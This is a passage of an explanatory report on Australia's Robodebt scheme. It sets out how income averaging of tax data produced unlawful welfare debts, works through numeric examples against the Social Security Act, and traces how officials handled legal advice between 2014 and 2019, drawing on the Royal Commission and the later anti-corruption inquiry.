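# What the Robodebt Royal Commission teaches about human oversight of automated government decisions

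## What Robodebt was and who was supposed to check it

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. A computer system compared the earnings each person had reported to the benefits agency with what employers had told the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the gap, the agency divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's earnings for each one. This method, called income averaging, did not on its own comply with social security law, and it often produced debts that people did not owe.

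The government that took office in 2022 set up a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) is the main source for what happened. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later re-examined the conduct of six individuals and published its conclusions in *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026).

### Fortnightly income and the three agencies

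Australia pays working-age benefits, such as unemployment and student payments, every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Earnings up to a set amount don't affect the payment, but above that amount the payment shrinks as earnings rise. Someone who earns more than the set amount from casual shifts in one fortnight and nothing in the next should therefore get a reduced payment and then a full one. Holmes explained in the overview of her report, reprinted at length by the law blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), that the payments exist to support people in periods of real need, so a person who earns little or nothing in a fortnight gets help then.

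Recipients had to declare their own earnings. Pay periods often straddled two benefit fortnights and casual wages varied, so honest people made mistakes, and some of them really were overpaid.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, paid benefits under the name Centrelink and ran Robodebt. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. The Australian Taxation Office held employers' annual reports of what they had paid each worker. Employers had to state a total and the period it covered, but that period could be as broad as the whole financial year. The tax office could therefore tell DHS how much a person had earned, but often not when they had earned it.

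DHS and DSS had separate ministers, lawyers and secretaries (the public servants who head departments). The people who wanted to use the tax data worked at DHS, while most of the expertise on whether the law allowed it was at DSS.

### Data-matching before 2015, and what changed

DHS had been comparing its records with tax data since a pilot in 2001, and had rolled the method out fully in 2004. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated about 20,000 of them, choosing the files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer would check the file, ask the recipient whether there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't one, require the employer to supply more specific pay information. DHS might raise a debt only after these steps. Officers seldom used averaging, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary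 of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information that gave some assurance the result was reliable.

That left about 280,000 discrepancies a year that nobody had looked at. The DHS officials who conceived the scheme in 2014 saw these as uncollected debts. Holmes thought they were mistaken, because a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and because the 20,000 files that staff already checked each year had probably yielded most of the money.

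The scheme first targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, about 289,000 a year. This was nearly everything the data matching had found. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, staff would have needed more than four decades to review them, so the projected savings depended on taking staff out of most cases.

Holmes identified five departures from the earlier practice, set out in barnoldlaw's extract. DHS now treated the tax-office figure as the primary evidence of earnings, even if neither employer nor recipient had confirmed it. The burden of producing evidence to settle whether a debt existed moved from the department to the recipient. Averaging became automatic whenever the recipient did not supply other information that DHS accepted. Nearly the whole process was to happen online. DHS also went back about five years, whereas it had previously run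 its reviews annually. When the scheme started, the department was still telling people on its website to keep their payslips for six months.

Automated decision-making means using a computer system to make an official decision or do part of the work of making one. By that definition, DHS was already doing it before 2015, since a computer picked out the discrepancies. But the earlier programme also had human review, in which an official examined the case and could obtain evidence and change the outcome. Human review requires both powers. Compliance officers who directed callers to a website, as DHS told them to do under the scheme, were not reviewing those callers' cases.

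### From pilot to closure

The scheme went through several versions. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for staff who answer customers' questions, lists four of them under the collective name Income Compliance Program.

Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015, and DHS began a pilot in April. Employees carried out the steps by hand in this first version, called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process. PAYG, or pay-as-you-go, is the system by which employers deduct income tax from wages. When a recipient did not respond, employees still used the tax-office figure to raise a debt. Only about 40 per cent of the people in the 2015 pilots made contact.

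DHS began a limited release of the automated version, the Online Compliance Intervention, in July 2016 and a full release that September. It went from a last trial batch of around 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating the pilot. By Christmas, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the matter from a debt collector. DHS paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements.

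Two more versions followed: Employment Income Confirmation from February 2017, and Check and Update Past Income from October 2018. By then the government had given up on running almost everything online and was hiring agency workers to take calls, but it still used averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department, these two versions used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debt calculations, depending on the financial year.

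Robodebt ended in stages, so some accounts date its end to 2019 and others to 2020. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts solely on that basis. The government promised refunds in May 2020 and closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

### Scale and cost

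Published totals for Robodebt differ, mostly because they count different things. A Senate committee's *Accountability and justice* gave one set in May 2022. Holmes gave another in 2023. When the government released her findings, it used a rounder number in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. All amounts are in Australian dollars.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
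|---|---|---|
| 866,857 | Possible overpayments that DHS first planned to review | Holmes, in barnoldlaw |
| About 433,000 people; $1.73 billion | Everyone against whom DHS raised an illegitimate debt, and the total of those debts | Senate committee, in *Accountability and justice* |
| About 381,000 people; almost $752 million | Those within that group whom the government pursued for repayment, and the sum involved | Senate committee, in *Accountability and justice* |
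| About 381,000 people; $746 million | People due a refund, and the total refunds | Holmes, in barnoldlaw |
| $1.751 billion | Debts the government wrote off | Holmes, in barnoldlaw |
| 470,000 | Debts, not people, that the government said in May 2020 it would repay | Government announcement |
| More than 500,000 | "Victims", a looser category | Prime Minister of Australia |

The $1.73 billion and $1.751 billion figures are so close that they probably both describe the total debt DHS had raised by averaging, whether or not people had paid it. If so, that total already includes the refunds, and adding them would count the same money twice. Neither 433,000 nor 381,000 includes the many people who received a letter, searched for old payslips and turned out to owe nothing. Under Employment Income Confirmation, about 48 per cent of people who received a first letter never had a debt raised against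 them.

The scheme cost the government more than it saved. The government budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme actually saved $406 million, less than a tenth of that amount, against about $971 million spent on building, running, suspending and unwinding it. The net cost was therefore about $565 million, a figure the Commonwealth accepted.

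These sums do not include the harm to recipients. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them, and Holmes discussed a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters. She was confident there had been others. Services Australia could not supply a number, and she accepted that reliable figures would be hard to gather.

### The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption inquiry

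A royal commission is an independent inquiry that an Australian government sets up to investigate a matter of public importance. It can demand documents, compel witnesses to give evidence and hold public hearings. It is not a court, and its findings carry no penalty. The Robodebt commission's terms of reference covered who set up the scheme, how and why they did so, and how officials and ministers handled risks, complaints and legal challenges. They also covered the use of private debt collectors and the scheme's human and economic effects.

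The Robodebt Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Direct evidence of what had happened was still often missing, so the Commission relied heavily on emails, briefs and drafts to reconstruct it. Many of its conclusions about what an official knew are inferences from those documents. They may well be right, but a later inquiry could hear further testimony and infer something different.

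Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter, which has since become public. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a permanent agency that investigates serious or systemic corruption in the federal public sector. In April 2024, the NACC decided to take no action. After complaints, its Inspector found that its head had mismanaged a declared conflict of interest with one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and decided in February 2025 that the NACC should investigate. A deputy commissioner ran the investigation, called Operation Myrtleford.

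The National Anti-Corruption Commission's remit was much narrower than Holmes's. It examined only particular events in three periods: the path to Cabinet approval in 2014–15, the departments' dealings with the Ombudsman and a consulting firm in early 2017, and legal advice inside DHS in 2018. It had to decide whether the conduct of each of the six people in those events was corrupt as defined by its own Act.

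The two inquiries also applied different tests. Holmes could find that an official's conduct had the effect of misleading someone, and to make a referral she needed only to consider that her information might raise a corruption issue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the conduct met a statutory definition. The relevant parts of that definition covered conduct that could adversely affect a public official's honest or impartial performance of their duties, and breach of public trust. Following High Court cases, the Commission required stronger proof for graver allegations. A criminal prosecution would have required admissible evidence capable of proving an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

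The NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. It referred neither of the two for prosecution, partly because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal court. A finding that someone was not corrupt does not mean the scheme was lawful or that the person did their job well. But the NACC's view deserves weight on disputed facts about what an individual knew or intended, because it examined all six again and heard another 33 witnesses in private. Most of the new evidence was testimony, since the documents it obtained from the two departments were largely duplicates of ones it already had.

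### The checks on paper

Quite a few people were responsible for stopping a scheme like Robodebt. Staff were closest to the cases. Compliance officers had powers to get evidence from employers, and any frontline worker could tell a manager that the debts looked wrong.

Lawyers were, in principle, the next check. Those at DSS could advise whether a proposal complied with social security law, and in late 2014 they warned that the proposed averaging might not. DHS had its own chief counsel. Either department could also consult the Australian Government Solicitor, in effect the government's own law firm, or seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General. Tax officers commit an offence if they disclose a taxpayer's affairs without a specific exception, so they had to satisfy themselves that giving the data to DHS was lawful. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner had guidelines on how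 agencies should match and keep such data.

Ministers and Cabinet then had to agree. To seek Cabinet's approval and funding for a new measure, a department writes a New Policy Proposal. A checklist that went with the proposal included a question about whether the measure needed legislation. The budget process is partly meant to identify legal and financial risks before ministers commit themselves.

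Recipients could challenge a DHS debt in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed benefit decisions until the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it in 2024. The AAT could set a debt aside. If the department thought the tribunal had the law wrong, it could appeal to a higher tier. If it did not appeal, the law still required the DSS secretary to have due regard to relevant AAT decisions when applying policy. The Federal Court could rule on whether a decision was lawful. These checks depended on recipients understanding their debts well enough to contest them, but the notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the amounts.

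The Commonwealth Ombudsman handles complaints about federal agencies. The office can also open an own-motion investigation, which needs no individual complaint and can examine a whole system. The acting Ombudsman opened one early in 2017 and published the result that April as *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The Ombudsman can recommend that a department change its practices but cannot order it to.

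## Checking the calculation against the statute

Most of these checks depended on somebody comparing the scheme's calculation with the Social Security Act 1991. DHS had a fixed rule for turning tax data into debts, and the Act set out how to calculate a payment and when an overpayment became a debt. A reader with both could have compared them without case files or a pilot.

### How the Act defined a payment and a debt

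Austudy, a payment for full-time students aged 25 or over, shows how the Act applied the fortnightly test. The calculation subtracts an amount that grows with the student's income for that fortnight from a maximum fortnightly rate. Wages count in the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a class action over the scheme, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) noted that the income tests had worked fortnight by fortnight since July 2010, the start of the earliest financial year DHS reviewed.

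An overpayment is a debt to the Commonwealth "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one. DHS relied on section 1223, which covers payments that a person was not entitled to receive. The debt for a fortnight is therefore what DHS paid minus what the person was entitled to, given their earnings in that fortnight.

In symbols, let x be the income earned in the fortnight, M the maximum payment and R(x) the reduction for income. The person is entitled to M − R(x), or to nothing if the reduction is larger than M. Income averaging left M and R alone and replaced x with

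A = 14 × Y ÷ D

where Y is the total on the employer's record and D is the number of days the record covers. The legal question is whether A can stand in for x.

### The algorithm, step by step

The best short description of the algorithm is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which the Commonwealth and Deanna Amato, a former student, agreed on for a test case. It covers the Employment Income Confirmation version of the scheme.

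DHS began by matching a person's tax-office and benefit records for a past financial year. It added up the tax-office totals from every employer the person had worked for at any time while on benefit, then multiplied the sum by the share of the year the person had spent on benefit (25 per cent for three months). It compared the result with the total the person had reported that year and treated any difference as a discrepancy.

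This step already relies on an average. The multiplier gives the right answer only if the person earned at the same rate on and off benefit, and people tend to claim benefits when they are earning less. DHS had for years used data-matching to choose files for investigation. The debt provisions did not stop it from using such a rough figure for that purpose, but the figure could not show that anyone owed money.

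Next DHS wrote to the person, gave the dates and earnings it held, and warned that it might apply them if it heard nothing within 28 days. The Act let DHS require information from anyone who might have it, including employers and banks. But according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed for Amato, DHS could demand a statement from a former recipient only about a matter that had arisen within the previous 13 weeks. DHS was asking about earnings from years before, and the Robodebt Royal Commission found that its letters did not claim to be formal notices under any of these powers.

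If the person did not respond, a compliance officer applied the tax data. The computer averaged the employer's total over the recorded employment period and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. The officer continued with the case only if the provisional debt exceeded $50.

The officer had to look for anything on file that might explain the difference. But under DHS's instructions, the earnings the person had reported at the time counted only if someone had verified them, while the averaged tax data counted anyway. DHS therefore often excluded the only evidence it held about the fortnight in question and used evidence about a different period.

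In the last step, the officer was to treat the averaged figures as accurate enough to establish a debt if two attempts to telephone the person had failed, or if a conversation had not cleared up the discrepancy. DHS then sent a notice, and added a 10 per cent penalty if the person had not supplied income information. The Act allowed that penalty only if the debt arose because the person had failed to give information the law required, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information.

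Averaging was usual under the earlier Online Compliance Intervention. According to DHS figures quoted by the Robodebt Royal Commission, by 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the programme.

### Why silence and an average did not prove a debt

The legal argument against the method has four premises:

1. A person's entitlement for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight.
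2. A total for a longer period, divided evenly, does not show what they earned in any one fortnight.
3. Before the government demands a debt, it must establish that it overpaid the person.
4. A person's failure to reply does not establish that.

If all four hold, DHS could not lawfully demand money on the strength of averaged tax data and an unanswered letter.

Nobody disputed the first premise. On the second, Victoria Legal Aid pointed out that the Act lets the department spread some kinds of income, but only in listed cases. One provision spreads certain lump sums over a year and expressly excludes income from work. Another averages earnings within a single payment period, which cannot exceed 14 days. A third applies to pensioners, and the government told Parliament when introducing this rule that it did not intend to spread casual earnings over more than a fortnight. It is hard to believe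 that Parliament wrote these exceptions so carefully but also left a general power to spread wages over a year without mentioning it.

Another defect in the tax data was that it recorded what an employer paid in a financial year, whereas Austudy recipients had to report what they earned in each fortnight. If a worker was paid in July for a shift in late June, the wages would appear in the following year's record.

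If someone earns the same wage every fortnight, though, averaging gives their actual fortnightly income. Murphy's June 2021 declaration allows for this. It invalidates a debt decision where DHS relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant fortnightly rate. Under the Solicitor-General's 2019 advice, the steady earnings also had to match the exact period the employer had declared. An average could therefore establish a debt when combined with evidence of steady earnings, but DHS did not look for that evidence.

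The third premise rests on older cases. In *Hangan* (1982), which concerned a forerunner of section 1223, the Federal Court held that officials had to determine that the conditions for recovery existed before they recovered an overpayment. Victoria Legal Aid contrasted this with tax law, under which a notice of assessment is conclusive evidence of the amount owing unless the taxpayer formally challenges it. Social security law has no equivalent, so officials could use a notice to inform a person of a debt but not to create one.

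The Commonwealth disputed the fourth premise, arguing that officers could infer from Amato's silence that she accepted the averaged figures. But a person who never received the letter would also be silent, and former recipients had no duty to keep their addresses up to date with DHS. Accepting silence in place of the missing evidence would reverse the burden of proof by making recipients disprove debts that the department had never proved.

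A missing payslip does not make an annual total any more informative about a particular fortnight. This weakens the better argument available to officials, that an agency must decide on the best evidence it has and that DHS averaged only after people had passed up a chance to supply something better. DHS already held the person's own fortnightly reports, which at least covered the right period. It could also have required payslips from the employer, as compliance officers did before 2015.

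The Commonwealth conceded the point before any court had to decide it, admitting in a defence filed in July 2020 that averaging could not validly establish a debt without other information showing a consistent fortnightly income. It later consented to Murphy's declaration. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, another Federal Court judge, Beach (2026), set aside the orders approving the 2021 settlement so that a larger one could replace it, but left the declaration in place.

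A person could still owe money even if the decision was invalid. Some recipients had under-reported their earnings, and the Commonwealth argued in the class action that it could keep what it had collected from them. The declaration concerns whether DHS had established the debt when it demanded the money.

### Whether averaging was a long-standing practice

Before 2015, DHS staff occasionally averaged a recipient's income, usually with the recipient's agreement. That agreement was itself evidence of steady earnings, which made the averaging defensible. The automated scheme used the same arithmetic without the agreement, so ministers and departments were only partly right when they defended it by insisting that the system had not changed.

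The defence also fits badly with the policy of the preceding decades. In ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Professor Peter Whiteford counted more than 20 amendments to social security legislation since 1980 that encouraged recipients to take part-time and casual work. Income averaging assumes steady earnings, so it works worst for the people who took up the work these amendments encouraged.

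"Income apportionment", a different practice, is more awkward because it really was old. Klapdor's *Miscalculation*, a paper from Australia's Parliamentary Library, describes how it worked. When staff could not tell which days a person had worked, or when pay periods straddled benefit fortnights, they spread the earnings on a payslip across two or more of those fortnights. In Klapdor's example, a casual worker's correct payment over 28 days is $526.50, but apportionment gives $463.80, which creates a false overpayment of $62.70. These errors are smaller than Robodebt's because apportionment moves earnings by days or weeks, whereas income averaging could move them by most of a year.

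Income apportionment was unlawful and went back to at least 1991, though DSS could not establish when or why it began. DSS estimates that it could affect 5.3 million debts, worth $4.3 billion in total and held by 2.9 million people. Klapdor adds that it probably affects many debts that DHS raised under Robodebt from payslips and bank statements, so DHS may have miscalculated debts even for recipients who supplied the documents it wanted.

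Long use of a method may help explain why an official thought it was acceptable. It doesn't affect whether the Act permitted the method, because a department cannot amend an Act through its own practice, even over thirty years.

### Three recipients with the same tax record

To make the second premise concrete, assume an income test with a free area of $104 a fortnight, so earnings up to that amount do not affect the payment. The payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The real thresholds changed over time and differed between payments, so the dollar results are illustrative. The example also leaves out working credit, which let some recipients discount part of their earnings before the test applied.

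Suppose a person earns $1,200 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly reporting no income. The employer's record shows $15,600 and gives the whole financial year as the period. At the matching step, DHS halves the total because the person was on benefit for half the year, and finds a discrepancy of $7,800 between that figure and the reported income of zero.

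The average is $15,600 ÷ 26 = $600 a fortnight. Earnings of $600 reduce the payment by $75 for the $150 between the two thresholds and by $207.60 for the $346 above the upper one, a total of $282.60. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, the false debt is 13 × $282.60 = $3,673.80. A 10 per cent penalty raises the debt to $4,041.18.

Two other people's employers sent the tax office the same record. Both people also spent 13 fortnights on benefit and reported no income, but their reports were wrong.

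| When the person worked | Earnings per fortnight on benefit | Earnings per fortnight off benefit | True overpayment | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only while off benefit | $0 | $1,200 | $0 | $3,673.80 |
| Steadily all year | $600 | $600 | $3,673.80 | $3,673.80 |
| Only while on benefit | $1,200 | $0 | Up to $8,353.80 | $3,673.80 |

The last true figure is 13 × $642.60, where $642.60 is the reduction for earnings of $1,200, but nobody can owe more than DHS paid them. All three people look the same in the data DHS used, so DHS would have sent each of them the same demand, which would have been right for only one.

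The result also depended on the employer's paperwork. If the first person's employer had entered the actual dates of the job, the average would have been $1,200 over fortnights when the person was not on benefit, and there would have been no debt. The recipient had no control over which dates the employer entered. Students were especially exposed to the problem because, as Whiteford wrote in an article for Austaxpolicy, the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Someone could work full-time from July, begin a course in February and have the earlier wages spread over the months of study.

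Averaging can also hide a real debt. Suppose someone on benefit all year alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and $208 the next, and reports none of it. In each working fortnight, the payment should have fallen by $52, half of the $104 earned above the free area, so over the year DHS overpaid 13 × $52 = $676. But average income is $104 a fortnight, which equals the free area, so averaging produces no debt.

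This follows from the income test. The first $104 of earnings does not reduce the payment and the rate of reduction then rises, so spreading a lumpy income evenly puts more of it in the bands with lower rates. For a person who is on benefit throughout the averaged period and always earns too little to lose the whole payment, averaging can only lower the total reduction or leave it unchanged. Averaging overstates the total when it brings in earnings from outside the benefit period, or when some fortnights' earnings were already high enough to cut the payment to nil. DHS therefore could not have fixed the method by reducing every debt by a standard percentage.

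### What a reader could have found in advance

Any of these examples would have been enough to reject the rule, and each takes a few minutes to work out with a calculator. The Act requires earnings for the fortnight, but the tax record often didn't contain them, and better programming could not recover figures the employer had never supplied. Anyone reading the procedure alone could also have seen that an unanswered letter would lead to a debt, and asked which section of the Act allowed that.

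Comparing the calculation with the statute would not have shown how many people DHS would wrongly bill, or for how much. That required data on how recipients' earnings varied, and a properly evaluated pilot could have supplied some. But Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials, and to the responsible minister at various points, that many recipients have casual or intermittent work. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) contrasted the scheme with machine-learning systems, whose behaviour is harder to foresee, and concluded that its harms were entirely predictable because its rule was so simple. Outsiders would have needed access to the rule to make this check, and the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny.

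Bugs in the software made matters worse. The online system sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, and it counted some wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But fixing these bugs would only have made the system apply the averaging rule more reliably. A tester who compared the corrected system's output with the specification would have passed it. Even the steady worker in the table, whose averaged debt is correct to the cent, would have received an invalid demand, because when DHS made the decision, it had no evidence that the earnings were steady.

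## Obtaining legal advice and acting on it

Government lawyers routinely compare proposals with statutes. Between late 2014 and September 2019, lawyers advised DSS or DHS four times that income averaging was unlawful or probably unlawful, and DHS kept averaging after the first three. The two main accounts of how that happened are the Attorney-General's Department's summary of Holmes's report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023) released, and the testimony that the National Anti-Corruption Commission later took from the officials involved.

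### The 2014 advice

The DHS compliance staff who designed the scheme were not lawyers and began with their own reading of the Act. In June 2014 they wrote that legislation was no barrier, citing a section that allows averaging only in specified circumstances. That October they described the idea to DSS officials in informal meetings without minutes. The DSS officials saw that it conflicted with the fortnightly income test and asked their department's lawyers about it.

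Those lawyers, who included Anne Pulford, had an accurate description of the plan, in which DHS would spread a person's annual income evenly and calculate a debt from the result. They advised that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The wording is mild, but DSS officials understood it. In January 2015 a colleague explained the legal position to Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, and strongly advised against the proposal. She later agreed that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal".

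DSS sent DHS the substance of the legal advice as a list of points but did not send the advice itself. The Legal Services Directions, which are binding rules for Commonwealth legal work, require an agency to take reasonable steps to share advice that is likely to be significant to another agency. Holmes found that DSS had not done so. At DHS, the general manager in charge sent the points to two of his staff with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Two compliance officials wrote the reply. They and the general manager later accepted that it did not sensibly answer the legal advice. One of the two officials also sent the general manager the section of the Act that their branch had misread in June.

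DHS didn't ask its own lawyers about the scheme's use of averaging, and on 6 January 2017, eighteen months after regular operation began, it still had no internal or external legal advice on it. By then DHS had long since removed the references to averaging from its briefing papers, and Cabinet had approved the scheme without seeing the 2014 advice. Holmes accepted that Wilson did not know in 2015 that DHS would go ahead with averaging, but found that she had avoided enquiring too closely. The DSS lawyers had advised on a proposal, and nobody at DSS was responsible for checking whether DHS had built the system they had advised against.

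### January 2017: the question comes back

When newspapers began reporting wrong debts, DHS's acting secretary asked for advice on the legal basis of averaging. The department's lawyers drafted the arguments they could find in its favour, prepared instructions for the Australian Government Solicitor and found a lawyer there who was ready to advise. The work then stopped, and Holmes found that the permanent secretary, Kathryn Campbell, had ordered this because she feared the Ombudsman would learn that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered that allegation and concluded that Campbell had not acted corruptly.

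Annette Musolino, the DHS chief counsel, returned from leave on 16 January. A senior lawyer told her that the department had plenty of advice on particular aspects of the scheme but none on the whole process. On Saturday 21 January Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme, emailed to ask for some quick advice and suggested it might be that DHS was calculating debts as it always had. She wanted to have something ready "but not scare the horses", and doubted that they needed outside advice yet.

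Musolino replied that evening that no existing advice covered the whole process and that the department could consider getting some. On the Monday she sent a colleague a list of seven possible legal issues. The fourth was whether DHS could lawfully average "absent any other income information", which was the right question. She recommended a full review "if the department wants assurance", but Golightly decided against it.

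Musolino told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she would have pushed harder for legal advice if she had believed there was a real problem, though probably through someone else: "I don't think I would have been brave enough to confront Malisa directly." Her explanation is circular, because she needed the advice to find out whether the scheme had a legal problem.

Emma Kate McGuirk, a DSS official, asked Pulford for further advice on 18 January, two days after DSS staff had met the Ombudsman's investigators. She distinguished between averaging as a "last resort", when a recipient had supplied nothing better, and averaging in other circumstances. Pulford advised that averaged tax data could justify raising a debt in the last-resort case.

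Holmes found that this advice was wrong and that Pulford most likely knew it. She thought the distinction was artificial, and that McGuirk had wanted a justification for continuing the scheme and had pressured Pulford to provide one. She did not find that McGuirk had dictated the answer. "Last resort" was also a poor description of the scheme, since by the end of that month DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against about three-quarters of the people subject to it.

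DSS now held two conflicting pieces of legal advice. In February another official asked Pulford to explain why they "appear different but don't contradict each other", and she gave an explanation that Holmes rejected. DSS had at first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. Officials could cite the later advice, although it did not refute the earlier advice.

The Office of Legal Services Coordination, part of the Attorney-General's Department, also asked about Robodebt. Agencies report significant legal issues to the office, and its staff had formed a preliminary view that Robodebt was one. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the office dropped the matter after a conversation in which Musolino indicated that there was no such issue to report. Nobody made a note of the conversation. The office could not compel a report, and it did not think to ask DSS, which had the 2014 advice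 on file. Holmes thought the scheme might have ended earlier if the departments had reported the issue.

### What the chief counsel told the new secretary

In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks argued in a lecture at an administrative law conference that averaging was inconsistent with social security law, and suggested that someone test it in the Federal Court. A DHS lawyer in the audience emailed Musolino a running summary. Musolino sent the main points to Campbell that evening and said none of the criticisms were new. Campbell wrote "Noted Thanks" on a printed copy. The legal division listed the matter in a weekly report as under consideration, but the lawyer whose branch was considering it could not recall any outcome.

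Renée Leon replaced Campbell as DHS secretary that September. Her introductory brief described the bad publicity and the Ombudsman's reassurance about the accuracy of the calculations. According to Leon, nothing in it suggested doubt about legality. In February 2018 Musolino told her about a tribunal decision against the department, and Leon wrote back, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied on 6 March that DHS had not, and that averaging was "defensible and reasonable", although debts based on it were more vulnerable on review.

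In that reply, DHS pointed out that the Ombudsman had not found averaging unlawful. But the Ombudsman had given substantial weight to the DSS secretary's assurance that the scheme was lawful. DHS was therefore treating another department's untested assurance as independent support.

Leon asked again after an academic article in April 2018 called the debts illegal. According to Leon, Musolino said they were confident in the scheme because of a "long-standing principle of administrative law" that officials may rely on the best available evidence. Holmes held that there is no such principle. Musolino later accepted that she had said something like this and maintained that she had believed it.

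Holmes made two findings of dishonesty against Musolino. The first was that in 2017 Musolino held back advice that averaging was unlawful because she expected executives not to want it. The second was that in 2018 Musolino overstated the case to Leon, relying on a principle she knew did not exist, because she feared that her earlier silence would come out. Both findings rest largely on inference. Holmes reasoned that Musolino's colleagues must have briefed her fully on the weak arguments they had found, and that a lawyer of her experience must have known the principle was false.

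The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Musolino had not acted corruptly. It found no evidence that the author of the key internal draft had emailed it to her. A colleague probably gave her a different version, which called the arguments for averaging "reasonable" and left out a recommendation to seek outside advice. The Commission also found that her March 2018 reply, which a branch of her division had drafted, reflected that division's view. Leon had testified that she first became aware of a question about lawfulness in April 2018, but the Commission found that Musolino had sent her the tribunal decision and written advice on averaging a month earlier.

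Given this, the case for dishonesty in 2017 looks fairly weak. Someone trying to hide the legal question would be unlikely to put it in an email and recommend a full review. Musolino's assurance in 2018 is harder to defend, even if she believed it. Nobody had done the review she had recommended more than a year earlier, and neither her written advice nor Leon's account of their conversation mentions that.

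### The draft that DSS never finished

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017. She asked to get outside advice, but her superiors refused. By mid-2018 a branch manager, Allyson Essex, shared her concern and was temporarily in a post senior enough to approve the request. Lumley instructed two DSS lawyers, Pulford and Anna Fredericks, on 11 July, and the law firm Clayton Utz delivered draft advice on 14 August.

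The Canberra Times reported from the hearings that the firm's lawyers had concluded the scheme was unlawful. InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022), recounting Pulford's evidence, described the draft advice as potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme. Officials agreed in September to prepare a submission to the minister. Essex then handed her acting role to a successor. She said she had told him about the advice, but he denied it, and Holmes believed him. In December Lumley, worried about what had become of the advice, emailed her director, who forwarded the message to Essex.

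Essex eventually left the department without getting the draft finalised or briefing the minister, the secretary or the deputy secretary. Holmes suggested Essex might have "dithered" because the advice would be so awkward for Campbell, who was by then running DSS. Campbell said she did not learn of the draft until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. DSS paid Clayton Utz's invoice but did not send the draft to DHS.

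The DSS legal unit did not follow up on the advice either. It left the officials who had asked for the advice to decide what to do with it, which seems to have been the usual practice in the public service. The New Daily's *Top lawyer admits ‘uncertainty’ of robodebt legality* (2023) reported that Paul Menzies-McVey, a former DSS chief counsel, admitted at the hearings that there had been concern while the scheme was running that it might be unlawful.

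A draft lets a lawyer check the facts with the client before committing to a conclusion, but at DSS, leaving the advice in draft meant nobody had to accept it, dispute it or pass it on. DHS kept raising debts based on averaging for another 15 months. Fredericks testified that independent advice could have led to the scheme being stopped. She was speaking with hindsight, but the Solicitor-General's opinion the following year did lead the government, eight weeks after DHS received it, to announce the end of debts based solely on averaging.

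### The 2019 opinions and Leon's delay

Madeleine Masterton, a former recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. On 7 March Leon agreed to ask the Australian Government Solicitor for comprehensive advice on Masterton's prospects. The next day Leon wrote to the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain". Holmes found this statement was misleading and had no proper basis.

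The Australian Government Solicitor sent draft advice on 27 March, and Leon received it the same day. Its lawyers thought Masterton had a good chance of winning on averaging. They recommended that the department consult senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, before deciding what to do about the scheme as a whole. Although the advice had been sought for one lawsuit, it plainly affected everyone with an averaged debt.

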